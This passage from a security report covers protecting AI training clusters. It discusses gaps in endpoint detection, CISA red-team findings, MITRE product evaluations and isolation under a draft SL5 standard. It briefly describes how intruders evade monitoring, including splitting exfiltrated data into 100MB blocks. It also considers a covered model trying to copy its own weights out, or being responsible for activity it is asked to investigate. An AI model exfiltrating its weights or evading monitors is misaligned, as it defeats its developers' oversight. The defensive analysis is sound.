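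The attackers had already scanned the network and found several webcams and a fingerprint scanner. One webcam ran a small version of Linux, had critical vulnerabilities, and had no endpoint detection agent. S-RM doubts it had enough storage to run one. The attackers took over the webcam, ran a Linux version of their ransomware on it, and encrypted files across the network through ordinary file sharing. Nobody was monitoring the webcam, so the security team did not see the increase in its traffic.

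S-RM found that victims had deployed EDR to some extent in 40% of the incidents it handled in 2024. S-RM is not called to the attacks that EDR stops, so this figure does not measure how often EDR fails. It does show that having EDR somewhere on a network is far from enough to make the network safe.

The BRICKSTORM intrusions were quieter and lasted much longer. BRICKSTORM is malware that gives an intruder continuing remote access to a device. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google and Mandiant, attributes the campaign to groups with suspected links to China. The intruders installed the malware on network appliances and virtualisation servers (machines that run many virtual computers) that do not support ordinary EDR agents. They went undetected for 393 days on average.

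From there, the intruders could reach systems that did have security software. In at least two cases, they copied virtual servers that held passwords and read the copies without switching them on, so the security software on those servers never ran. In several other cases, they logged in to internal code repositories with legitimate credentials and downloaded the contents.

The intruders also reacted to being noticed. After one victim began investigating, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal server, with a timer that kept it inactive until a date months later. An organisation that cleaned up the devices it knew about and then watched closely for a few weeks could have missed it.

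A training environment has plenty of equipment like this. Yoder and colleagues list firewalls, virtualisation platforms and file storage among the appliances to check, and a training environment's file storage holds the checkpoints. Compute nodes also belong on the list if the operator has exempted them from running agents.

The best defense is to know what is on the network and watch the traffic of any device that can't run an agent. Yoder and colleagues recommend searching for live network addresses that do not appear in the EDR reports. They add that an appliance's management address rarely needs to contact the internet except for updates and crash reports, so other connections are suspicious. S-RM recommends putting devices such as webcams on a separate network. These measures should be easier to apply in a dedicated training cluster than in an office, because the equipment changes less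 often and the storage network doesn't need webcams.

### Harm that outlasts the intruder

Isolating a machine stops an intruder from using it, but a stolen password still works on any system that accepts it. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders installed their malware with credentials from a password vault they had opened earlier. Even if the organisation had found and isolated the vault server in between, those credentials would have worked until someone changed them.

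Hugging Face had to do much more than disconnect machines. It closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised nodes, revoked the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also had to check its published software and public models for tampering, and found no evidence of any. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them.

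Revocation works well if the organisation knows which credentials the intruder saw. There is no equivalent for stolen weights.

An altered checkpoint harms the run only once the job restarts from it. Meta's failure rate, given earlier, works out to nearly eight a day on 16,384 graphics processors. If the illustrative cluster has four processors in each node and fails at the same rate per processor, it restarts about twice a day, so the job could load the altered weights within hours. Every later checkpoint would then be trained from those weights.

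Suppose an intruder alters a training run on day 20 of 60 and the staff discover it on day 50. They can isolate the intruder's machine in a second, but to be sure of removing the alteration they have to restart from a clean day-20 checkpoint. That discards 30 days of work on 1,000 machines, or 720,000 machine-hours. The checkpoint may also be gone. Keeping hourly checkpoints of 2 terabytes each for 30 days would take 1.44 petabytes, so the operator may well have deleted most of them. An intruder might delete the rest, as ransomware groups now routinely target their victims' backups.

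The best response is to prepare for recovery before an intrusion, by using credentials that expire quickly and keeping some older checkpoints in storage that the cluster's administrators can't alter.

### Testing four common defences

Security teams often answer these problems with tamper protection, logs kept off the machine, automatic isolation, and alarms that go off when an agent stops reporting. Each helps with some of them:

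| Defence | Too many alerts | Slow response | Agent depends on its machine | Devices without an agent | Lasting harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper protection | No | No | Yes, against administrator rights; weak against kernel access | No | No |
| Logs kept off the machine | No | No | Partly; earlier records survive | Only if the devices send logs | Partly; they show what to revoke or restore |
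| Automatic isolation | No | Yes, if the alert is reliable | Only if the network enforces it | Only if the network enforces it | No |
| Alarm when an agent goes silent | No | Slightly | Yes, if the agent stops; no, if it sends false reports | Yes, with a full list of devices | No |

Tamper protection has the narrowest use. It keeps the agent running, but a running agent can still send an alert that nobody reads.

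Logs kept off the machine are useful because an intruder who takes over a node can't change what the agent has already sent, unless they also break into the log service. Records of the intruder's earliest steps, before they have administrator rights, are therefore the most likely to survive. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct an intrusion into its systems from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company used the results to identify which credentials to replace.

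Logs help only if the organisation keeps them long enough. Kutscher warns that under the common 90-day limit, investigators cannot see how an intrusion of nearly 400 days began. At an assumed 500 bytes per event, the illustrative cluster's billion daily events take up 500 gigabytes a day. Keeping them for 400 days would need 200 terabytes, a modest amount for an organisation that already stores petabytes of training data.

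Automatic isolation solves the problem of speed but makes false alerts much more disruptive. If every alert led to isolation, the 1,000 false ones would cut off a node about every 86 seconds, and the training job would hardly run. The operator therefore has to reserve isolation for alerts that are very unlikely to be wrong, and a careful intruder tries not to cause those. An attacker who wants to disrupt the training could also trigger isolation on purpose.

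The effectiveness of isolation also depends on what enforces it. If the agent blocks the machine's connections, an intruder who controls the agent may be able to stop it from doing so. The agent may also be unable to block direct memory transfers between nodes. Blocking the node at the network switch avoids both problems and also works for a webcam or a storage appliance.

Raising an alarm when an agent goes silent takes comparatively little effort. Agents normally contact the central service at regular intervals, so the service can raise an alarm when one misses several check-ins in a row. This would catch an intruder who stops the agent, or who cuts off its telemetry as Alachkar and colleagues did. Hardware failures would cause about two false alarms a day on the illustrative cluster, few enough for staff to investigate every one. They would have to do so without assuming that each was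 another hardware failure.

The same alarm can cover devices that never had an agent, if the operator compares the agents' reports with a list of everything live on the network. The webcam in the Akira case would have appeared on that list as a device that had never reported. The alarm would not catch an agent that keeps reporting on time while an intruder in the kernel controls what it sends.

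## How often do endpoint tools stop an intrusion when they are tested?

In August 2026, CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory about its own red team's attacks on two unnamed American organisations. A red team tests an organisation's defences by attacking it with permission. The team attacked both organisations at the same time, with similar methods. Organisation A works in government services, and Organisation B is a water utility.

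Endpoint tools raised alerts at both organisations. Nobody at Organisation A acted on them, while staff at Organisation B cut off the red team within 20 minutes. The red team still gained control of the Windows domain at both, though at Organisation B it first needed the utility to let it back in. A domain is a group of Windows machines that share a central list of accounts, and an intruder who controls it can log in to almost any of those machines as almost any user.

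### Organisation A

The attackers began with a web application that still had its default passwords. They used it to send phishing emails (messages that trick people into running a harmful program) from an internal address, and gained control of four workstations. They then exploited badly configured account settings, found passwords stored in plain text, and reached three sensitive business systems, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

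That headline is accurate about the staff but misleading about the tools. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the SOC received low- and medium-severity EDR alerts about the red team and didn't respond to them, and compliancehub.wiki (2026) quotes CISA saying so. Thousands of false alerts, many rated more severe, had buried the real ones.

Staff examined at least one real alert, about a server that manages other machines, but closed it as a false positive because they couldn't work out who owned the server. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organisation had several security operations centres (SOCs) using different EDR products, and that none could see what the others saw. The red team checked whether anyone had noticed the intrusion by reading SOC email and recording keystrokes on SOC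 workstations.

An auditor who asked would have learned that Organisation A had EDR, and the vendor could truthfully say that its product had detected the intrusion, but the organisation could have learned little from either fact about its chances of stopping an intrusion.

### Organisation B

Three employees at the water utility clicked on malicious links. The red team's program set off a medium-severity EDR alert each time it ran, and staff isolated the three workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The red team lost its access before it could spread.

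To continue the test, CISA switched to an "assume breach" exercise, in which testers start inside the network. IT staff who knew about the test ran the red team's program on an ordinary internal machine. The team then found a service account's password in plain text in a configuration file. That account had excessive rights over one of the servers that run the domain, and the team used those rights to take over the whole domain. The team later gained access to every employee's email.

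The utility's defences did stop one later step. The red team reached a gateway machine leading towards the industrial control network, but The Hacker News reports that the gateway blocked outgoing internet traffic, so the team couldn't control it remotely. Paganini notes that the SOC then quarantined the machine. Other alerts flagged the red team's activity in the utility's cloud accounts, but only after the team had got in.

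In the first phase at Organisation B, the utility stopped a real break-in attempt on its own. In the second, CISA measured how much damage an intruder could have done if the staff had missed those three alerts. The second result is still partly a failure of detection, because the SOC was working throughout and didn't stop CISA's team before it controlled the domain.

WaterISAC, the water industry's security information body, says in its summary *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) that the utility did better because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, not because it had a bigger budget.

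Even so, 20 minutes would have been too slow against the fastest criminal groups in CrowdStrike's figures.

### CISA's earlier exercises

CISA described two similar tests in 2024. Its first report, published in July, covered a 2023 test at a large federal agency. The red team imitated a state's hackers and gave the agency's SOC no warning. It broke into a group of servers running Solaris, an operating system related to Linux, through a web server that the agency had left unpatched. It separately entered the Windows network by phishing and took over the domain. It also moved from the agency into a partner organisation.

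After five months, the SOC still didn't appear to be investigating, so the red team told it about the attack. CISA found that the agency's EDR products had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing program, but staff did not always review EDR alerts as part of their daily work. The monitoring tools also failed to flag 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic that a fault in one of the team's programs produced in an afternoon.

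The agency's system administrators noticed odd activity on the Solaris servers and spent weeks investigating it, but they didn't tell the SOC. The red team saw them searching and reinstalled its access elsewhere.

The defenders also relied heavily on recognising particular tools. After finding one of the team's programs, they wrote rules that detected several similar ones but none of the six other remote-control frameworks the team was using. A well-funded real intruder would probably also use more than one framework.

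The most useful part of this test for judging EDR came after the red team revealed itself. The two sides worked together for three months and made responding quickly to EDR alerts part of the daily routine. The SOC then began to identify new attempts to move between machines. Better rules and logs also contributed to the improvement, but much of the agency's earlier failure evidently came from how people used the products.

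The second test, reported in November 2024, lasted about three months at a critical infrastructure organisation. The red team sent phishing emails to 13 people, one of whom ran two harmful programs, but the organisation's defences stopped these programs from giving the team access. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* credits EDR with blocking the initial phishing program, but nobody read or responded to the alert.

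The tool succeeded here, but it only delayed the attackers. They searched the organisation's public servers and found a web shell (a hidden page that runs commands) left over from an earlier security test. They used it to enter a Linux web server, and within about two weeks they had taken over the Windows domain.

CISA concluded that EDR had "largely failed to protect the organization". EDR detected only a few of the team's programs on Windows and Linux. One group of old machines had no EDR, and the team stayed on them unnoticed throughout the assessment.

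The organisation did better once its staff began searching the Linux systems for signs of intrusion, after CISA had officially warned them about the flaw and the web shell. Over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. They relied on records of network traffic, and they noticed someone using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would stop intervening and only watch, so that the test could continue.

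A real intruder would not have sent the warning, so the result may overstate how well the defenders would have done on their own. But because of the agreement to stand down, the test doesn't show whether they would eventually have removed the team completely.

The four organisations compare as follows:

| Organisation | What the endpoint tools did | What the staff did | How far the red team got |
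| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal agency (published July 2024) | Quarantined several tools, including the first phishing program | Did not always review EDR alerts; the SOC learned of the attack from the red team after five months | Whole domain, and into a partner organisation |
| Critical infrastructure organisation (published November 2024) | Blocked the first phishing program; detected few of the later ones | Left that alert unread; removed much of the team's access after CISA's warning | Whole domain and several sensitive systems |
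| Organisation A (published August 2026) | Raised low- and medium-severity alerts | Did not respond | Whole domain, sensitive systems and cloud accounts |
| Organisation B (published August 2026) | Raised a medium-severity alert for each of three programs | Isolated all three workstations within 20 minutes | Lost its first access; took the domain from a machine the utility provided |

Endpoint tools reacted to the red team in all four cases, but only Organisation B's staff stopped the team's first successful entry from spreading. Four cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, since the usual 95% confidence interval for one success in four runs from about 1% to 81%. Even that range assumes that CISA picked the organisations at random, which it didn't. Starks describes the 2026 tests as voluntary and carried out on request, and adds that CISA has seldom published reports of this kind.

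Defenders did worse in an earlier exercise that CISA reported in 2023. The organisation had a mature security posture but never detected the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. A multifactor authentication prompt (a request for a second proof of identity besides the password) did keep the team out of one sensitive system.

Real intrusions can follow the same pattern as the tests. In an advisory on a break-in at a federal agency, CISA says that EDR alerts led to its discovery, but that the agency had not been reviewing such alerts continuously. Without EDR, the agency might have found the intruder later or not at all.

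### Provoking a response on purpose

In the November 2024 exercise, CISA tested whether defenders could find an intruder who was trying to stay quiet. It also carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response, to test whether defenders would notice a careless intruder.

Some defences worked. When the team put a well-known malicious file on one of the servers that run the domain, the endpoint protection removed it. When the team created new administrator accounts on individual machines, an automatic process stripped the accounts of their administrator rights, but it did not delete them, and nobody detected what had happened.

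Other actions went unnoticed. The organisation reported no reaction when the team used a stolen domain administrator's account to run commands on several workstations and domain servers. The commands went through a standard administration tool, so the endpoint software had no obviously malicious file to remove. A stolen account on a training cluster would pose much the same problem.

The team also added new accounts to the domain administrators group. The organisation had an alert for this, but someone had disabled it. After staff switched it back on, the team repeated the action and the alert appeared. Tests like this are valuable partly because they find mistakes that a list of installed products would not reveal.

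The team also tried to send out 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data. A web proxy, which passes traffic between the internal network and the internet, probably blocked the first attempt. The team then succeeded by sending the same data in blocks of 100 megabytes. The organisation responded correctly by blocking the address the team was using and removing the team from the compromised machine, but it did so hours later, too late to protect the data.

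The team finished by displaying fake ransomware on several workstations. Of nine users, two reported it to the security staff, who then identified every machine that had run it. Five others probably just restarted their computers.

### Laboratory tests of products

CISA's exercises test a whole organisation, so it's hard to use them to compare EDR products. Researchers and vendors compare products in laboratories, where they can run the same attack against many of them.

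Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) tested leading endpoint products in *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Detection and Response Systems against Advanced Persistent Threats Attack Vectors*. They ran four attacks, each using a different kind of file to start a remote-control program on a Windows machine. They concluded that the products failed to prevent and log most of the attacks.

Results varied a lot between products. One product blocked all four attacks. Others detected an attack without blocking it, and in one case the harmful program ran for about 15 minutes.

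The study is five years old and vendors have had time to respond to it, so it can't be used to identify the best product today. It is still good evidence that two products sold for the same purpose can perform very differently against the same attack, and that a buyer should test them before choosing.

MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, runs the best-known public evaluations. It chooses one or more real hacking groups and re-enacts their methods on a laboratory network where vendors have installed their products. It breaks the attack into small actions called substeps and records what each product detected. Blocking features are turned off for the detection test, because a product that stopped the first substep would not be tested on the rest. A separate test measures blocking. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the vendors, and vendors tend to cite the figures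 that suit them best.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed several years of these results. In one evaluation, a vendor claimed full coverage although its product had missed 22 of the 174 substeps. The product picked up the other 152 but raised an alarm for only 64 of them, or about 37% of all substeps.

MITRE groups the substeps into larger steps, so a vendor can miss many substeps and still claim 100% coverage if it counts a step as covered whenever its product detected any part of it. Buyers should ask whether the percentage counts steps or substeps, and whether "detected" means that the product raised an alarm or only recorded the activity.

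An endpoint tool with an alarm rate of 37% would still probably raise an alarm during an intrusion, because an intruder has to take many steps. If each step had an independent 37% chance of raising an alarm, an intruder who took ten steps would set off at least one about 99% of the time, and the first would come after two or three steps on average. This fits CISA's experience, since EDR reacted to the red team at all four organisations in the table.

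The assumption of independence overstates the defender's chances, however, because an intruder who has studied a product can choose the steps it tends to miss. All ten steps may then have a low chance of raising an alarm. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one alarm falls to about 40%. It is reasonable to expect the earlier, higher figure for an ordinary criminal and something closer to 40% for a state that has bought the same product and practised against it.

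Shen and colleagues also drew each attack as a graph of substeps, linking one action to another when the first started a program or produced data that the second used. Analysts need these links to trace an intrusion from one machine to the next. A product that misses a few connecting substeps may leave the analyst with several unexplained fragments, even though missing the same number at the edges of the graph may still leave the overall attack clear.

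MITRE has changed its evaluations since then. In 2024 it began testing for false positives. In earlier rounds, a product that raised an alarm for everything would have scored perfectly on detection but been useless in practice, as Organisation A's experience suggests. The 2025 round was the first to include attacks on cloud systems.

Eleven vendors took part in that round, including CrowdStrike, ESET, Sophos and Trend Micro. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne had taken part in earlier rounds but did not take part in that one. CrowdStrike reported 100% detection and 100% protection with no false positives.

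A perfect score is a good result, but CrowdStrike earned it in a laboratory, against attacks MITRE chose, with its own staff operating the product. A customer using the same product may not stop every intrusion. Three major vendors didn't take part, so buyers can't compare those vendors' products with the others on the same attacks.

### What each kind of test can show

The main weakness of MITRE's design is that vendors prepare for it. They know in advance which groups MITRE will imitate, they configure their products themselves, and they can change the settings during the evaluation and try again. The results therefore show roughly the best a product can do against a known style of attack. An ordinary customer, with fewer experts and default settings, should expect weaker results.

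MITRE's laboratory is also more orderly than a working organisation. It has no researchers running unfamiliar programs and no servers without a known owner. A false-positive test can include some harmless actions, but it can't reproduce the thousands of alerts that hid the red team at Organisation A.

Small independent tests such as Karantzas and Patsakis's avoid some of these problems, since vendors can't prepare for the exact attack. But four attacks are too few to judge a product well, and running a program on one machine is only the start of an intrusion. A product that misses the first program might well catch the intruder an hour later, while one that blocks it might miss someone who logs in with a stolen password and runs no new program.

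Red team exercises are the most realistic tests, because they include the staff, the old equipment and the forgotten passwords. They also measure the most important outcome, which is whether the intruder gets what they came for. But each exercise tests a single organisation at a single time, and when the organisation fails, it's often hard to tell how much the EDR product contributed. In the November 2024 exercise, CISA found at least three other causes, including weak barriers between networks, badly protected keys and a known flaw that managers had decided to tolerate.

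A red team also works under limits that a real attacker doesn't have. In that exercise, CISA's team did not explore one industrial control screen because it was running out of time, and it reported dangerous flaws to the organisation as it found them. A state with several years to work would have neither limit, so passing a test by a small red team over a few months is far from proof of SL5 security.

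### Applying the results to a training cluster

None of these tests involved a cluster of accelerators, and there appears to be no public test of endpoint detection on one. Most of the evidence comes from Windows machines in offices. MITRE has included some Linux machines, but an ordinary Linux server is very different from 1,000 nodes running one job.

The Linux part of the November 2024 exercise probably comes closest to an attack on a training cluster. After gaining root access on one web server, the red team could read a shared file system holding the home directories of hundreds of users. There it found 61 private keys for logging in to other machines, including two for accounts with root access to hundreds of servers. Within a week of first getting in, the team had spread to several Linux servers. The shared storage on a training cluster has a similar weakness.

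The team also took over a server that managed other machines, much as a cluster's management zone does, and used it to reach six sensitive systems. Defenders discovered the intrusion, but in a real attack they would have had to shut the server down, interrupting hundreds of systems. An operator in the middle of a two-month training run would face a similar choice and might delay the shutdown.

The defenders in that exercise caught the team partly by comparing its logins with normal behaviour. This method should work better on a cluster dedicated to one training job, where it should be easy to spot an administrator's key suddenly being used to log in to 50 nodes at three in the morning.

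The tests also provide little evidence about theft on the scale of a large model. The 1 gigabyte that CISA's team sent out is one two-thousandth of the illustrative 2-terabyte checkpoint. Sending the whole checkpoint in blocks of 100 megabytes would take 20,000 transfers. An organisation that reacted hours after the first ten might stop most of the rest, or a patient thief might spread them over months and never be noticed. No public test has covered either case.

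An organisation could find out more by attacking its own cluster. On the illustrative cluster, a red team could start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to copy a checkpoint to another part of the storage, change a few files in the training data, and reach the management zone. The organisation would record whether each action left telemetry, whether it raised an alert, how long staff took to respond, and whether the response interrupted the training job. It should repeat the test on a working day with hundreds of other jobs running, because the problem that defeated Organisation A would not show up on a quiet cluster.

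## What does it take to cut a training environment off from other networks?

At the water utility, CISA's red team couldn't control the gateway machine it had reached, because the machine couldn't send traffic to the internet. Isolation applies the same restriction to a whole training environment. Organisations isolate systems to very different degrees, and people use "air-gapped" for several of them.

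### Four degrees of isolation

The weakest form of isolation is a filtered connection, in which a firewall or proxy between the environment and the internet passes only traffic that its rules allow. The illustrative 1,000-node cluster might be able to reach only one approved server, from which it fetches Python packages. A tampered package on that server would still get in, and an intruder could still send data out by making it look like permitted traffic. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, describe this arrangement as normal for AI data centres, which often depend on a steady supply of outside data. They add that some high-security centres also limit how fast data can pass through the gateways.

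A separate network segment has no direct route to the internet. Staff reach it from the office network through a few controlled gateways, so logins, files and commands still travel in both directions. The segment can be physically separate, with its own switches and cables, or logically separate, with shared switches that keep its traffic apart. Logical separation is cheaper, but an intruder who gains control of the switches can undo it.

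Segmentation works well for management equipment. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely even when its operating system has failed. An intruder who controls these processors can operate below the operating system and any EDR agent on every node. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing standards, therefore recommends isolating the management networks. Dividing up the compute nodes is much harder, because most of a training cluster's traffic runs between its own machines, in volumes that are difficult to inspect at internal borders. The operator can isolate all 1,000 nodes as a group but can't easily isolate them from one another.

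A one-way link, often called a data diode, uses hardware to make data flow in only one direction. A typical design has a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no software fault can send anything back. An inward link lets in documents and patches and gives stolen weights no way out, though harmful software can still enter and do damage without outside control. An outward link lets the cluster send logs to analysts elsewhere and keeps out an attacker's commands, but stolen weights could also leave through it. One-way links are awkward to use because the receiver can't confirm that a file arrived, and ordinary downloads need such replies. Installing one link in each direction restores two-way communication, although under tighter control than an ordinary connection.

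With a full air gap, nothing crosses by network and people carry everything on drives or other media.

| Kind of isolation | What can still get in | What can still get out | Can an outsider control a program inside in real time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered connection | Anything from an approved source | Anything that passes as permitted traffic | Yes, if the commands pass the filter |
| Separate segment | Logins, files and commands through the gateways | The same, in reverse | Yes, by taking over a gateway or an account that may use it |
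| One-way link inwards | Data, software and commands | Nothing by network | No, because no replies come back |
| One-way link outwards | Nothing by network | Logs, or anything else the sender can put on the link | No |
| Full air gap | Whatever people carry in | Whatever people carry out, and any signals the equipment leaks | No, unless someone secretly adds a connection |

Only the last row is an air gap by CISA's definition, which rules out automated logical connections as well as physical ones. Software suppliers often use the term for a product that runs without internet access, even if the customer's whole office can log in to it. Engineers may also use it with only the internet in mind and forget the office network, where an intruder is likely to start. The loose usage is also convenient, because almost every working system has to exchange something with the outside, and "air-gapped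 except for the update server" is long to say.

Even specialists use the term "air-gapped" loosely. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call the most protected parts of the network "air-gapped subnetworks", but they let code and requests to the model cross the boundaries. Anyone relying on a claim that a cluster is air-gapped should ask what crosses the boundary, in which direction, and who must approve it.

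### The network in the draft SL5 standard

Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, is the most detailed public plan for isolating AI training from state attackers. It assumes RAND's SL5 attacker, which has 1,000 specialists, up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of the public state of the art. This attacker can also use state infrastructure and access built up over decades, so it may have a foothold at a supplier before the developer places its first order.

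It would make little sense to spend a billion dollars stealing a model like GPT-4, which cost $78 million to train, according to a figure RAND cites. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose models could speed up work on their own successors. The standard protects "covered models", those above a capability threshold set by the developer, along with research that would help a rival build something similar. Unlike RAND's levels, it is also meant to keep the models intact and available.

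The SL5 network, where the developer builds, trains and internally uses its models, has no connection to any external network. It can still span several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

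It's debatable whether a network like this has an air gap. If a link between two sites runs over a telecoms company's lines, only encryption separates the network from equipment the developer doesn't control. Thiergart and colleagues say it's an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

The SL5 network contains the weight enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to a covered model's weights to train it, fine-tune it, run it or examine its internal workings. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities may not connect directly by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A thief stealing the weights over the network would therefore have to get them across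 two boundaries, the inner of which limits the transfer speed.

The building also needs protection, because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and draws power in patterns that vary with its work, and someone with the right receiver can learn from both. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lists such leaked signals as an attack method, alongside digital access to air-gapped networks. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put all SL5 equipment in "red zones", which they base on the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with radio shielding and soundproofing, and dedicated equipment smooths the power supply. The zones have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and visitors enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Racks in the weight enclaves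 have their own shielding.

Nobody may bring wireless devices, including phones, into a red zone, and staff must remove or disable the wireless hardware in any equipment kept there. The ban also covers cameras, microphones and video conferencing. A laptop with working wireless could connect the isolated network to a phone in the car park, and the connection wouldn't appear on any network diagram.

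The draft doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It also lets the company's security chief certify the rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. I expect it to give less, because the security chief works for the company, whose schedule depends on the certificate.

### Why research stays outside the enclaves

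Researchers need to write code, run it, see it fail and change it, often many times a day. But protecting the weights requires that nothing run until someone has tested and approved it. Thiergart and colleagues put the two kinds of work in different places so that each can follow its own routine.

In an enclave, machines run only programs on an approved list, and the developer must test and sign all code before it goes in. Staff can't use interactive coding tools there. In the rest of the SL5 network, code that hasn't passed full human review may run, but only on confined machines with few privileges.

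Suppose a covered model in an enclave designs an experiment on a new training method. The plan, which may be only a few pages of text and code, crosses the boundary to the wider network, where a confined machine runs the experiment on a small model and sends back the results. If the code is harmful, the harm occurs on a machine with no direct access to the trillion weights. Once the method works, staff test and sign a version of the code for the full training run.

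The arrangement also makes sense if the danger is that the covered model itself might try to copy itself out, because its experiments run on machines that don't hold its weights.

This design has two weaknesses. First, people who study a model's internal workings need its weights, so their research can't move to the less strict part of the network. They would have to do largely exploratory work without interactive coding. Second, research ideas are also valuable, and many algorithmic secrets sit in the less strict part. Thiergart pointed out in her 2025 talk that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to protect than a large file of weights.

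### What isolation costs

Patches reach an isolated cluster late. If staff carry software into the illustrative cluster once a week, after two days of checks, a patch takes five and a half days on average to arrive. Only about one in seven arrives within the three days that CISA gave federal agencies to fix the Ray flaw. Emergency deliveries would help, but each one puts pressure on the people doing the checks. The delay is less dangerous than it would be on a connected cluster, because an outsider can't reach the unpatched program directly, but it still helps an insider or an intruder who got in some other way. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers has fallen steeply since 2018.

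An air gap also makes new software slower to install. A researcher on a connected machine can install a library in a minute. Behind an air gap, someone has to fetch the library and everything it depends on, check it all and carry it in. Operators usually reduce this work by keeping an internal copy of the most common packages, but others still have to be brought in by hand. Training data is fairly easy to carry, since a billion documents at 5 kilobytes each come to 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Screening the documents before they enter takes far more effort.

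Repairs need more people because at least two authorised people must be present in a red zone, and a supplier's engineer without the highest clearance needs a constant escort. The illustrative cluster has about two failures a day. If even a quarter of those need someone at the rack, the site will have a supervised visit every other day for the whole run.

Staff also can't work from home, since every screen that connects to the network has to be in a red zone. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get a developer's engineers to move to data centres in the desert, and that strict government-style compartments would reduce productivity too much. Shielded city offices on encrypted links are a reasonable compromise, because engineers don't have to move, although they have to work without phones or windows.

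Perhaps the largest drawback is commercial. The public can't reach any system on the SL5 network, so a developer couldn't sell access to a covered model from inside it in the usual way. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models at SL5 at all. The draft standard assumes that the most advanced models will earn more of their value from internal research than from customers. If that assumption is wrong, developers will have a strong reason to keep their best models below the threshold for protection.

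### Training across several sites

Developers increasingly want to train one model in several places, because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which is linking data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together in near real time. They warn that such links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic.

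Under the draft SL5 standard, enclaves at different sites can't connect directly and must exchange large files on drives. That is too slow for ordinary training across sites, which combines the results after each step. If the illustrative run takes a step every ten seconds for 60 days, it has about 518,000 steps, but a daily courier would allow only 60 exchanges. Each exchange would fit on one drive, since a set of updates for all one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes.

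Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could do reinforcement learning with one exchange of data a day. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing time, and each site can do it alone, so this kind of training should tolerate delay better than most. It is unclear whether it would tolerate a whole day, because each site's model would drift away from the others in that time. Encryption and the courier would also have to protect valuable data each time it left a shielded building.

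The paper acknowledges that its rule might make training across sites infeasible, and it calls for evidence on whether network links could be safe enough to relax the rule. Until there is an answer, a developer planning an SL5 site would be wise to assume a training run has to fit in one facility.

### Endpoint detection without the vendor's cloud

Isolation also weakens endpoint detection and response (EDR), the other main control. An EDR agent cut off from its vendor's cloud can still record events, apply the rules stored on its machine and block a program. But it can't check whether a suspicious file has appeared elsewhere, and the vendor's analysts can't see its alerts.

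Operators of disconnected networks usually run the central endpoint detection service themselves. Some vendors sell a management server that customers can install on their own machines, and open-source alternatives exist. Staff download new detection rules on a connected computer, check them and carry them in with the other updates. The operator also needs its own analysts with access to the isolated network, which is a serious expense if they have to work in a red zone around the clock.

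NIST's general rule on malware protection, which Thiergart and colleagues keep in their standard, calls for automatic updates as new releases become available. Behind an air gap, updates can install automatically only after someone has brought them inside. On the weekly schedule above, the cluster's detection rules would be between two and nine days behind everyone else's. This delay significantly weakens protection against criminals, whose tools vendors learn to recognise quickly. It matters less against a state using a tool made for one target, because the vendor's cloud probably wouldn't have recognised that tool anyway.

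The delay does let staff test each update on a spare node, so they can catch a faulty one like CrowdStrike's before it reaches the other nodes.

A one-way link can keep outside analysts involved by sending them telemetry, but it could also be used to steal the model's weights. The illustrative cluster's full telemetry comes to about 500 gigabytes a day, and a link with that capacity could carry all 2 terabytes of weights in four days. Sending only the alerts is much safer. A thousand alerts a day at 10 kilobytes each total 10 megabytes, and sending the weights at that rate would take more than 500 years. However, the outside analysts would then see the alerts without most of the surrounding events, and would have to ask someone inside to look further.

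Unlike most operators of disconnected networks, AI developers can run their own language models inside the network as analysts. Hugging Face's experience suggests that this can work well for connecting scattered signals. Relying on it would be unwise if the same model might be responsible for the activity under investigation.

Isolation makes some detection easier because no program on an air-gapped cluster should need to contact an outside address, so even one attempt is worth investigating. On a connected cluster, programs contact outside addresses all day, and analysts have to decide which contacts are suspicious.

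### How far developers isolate training today

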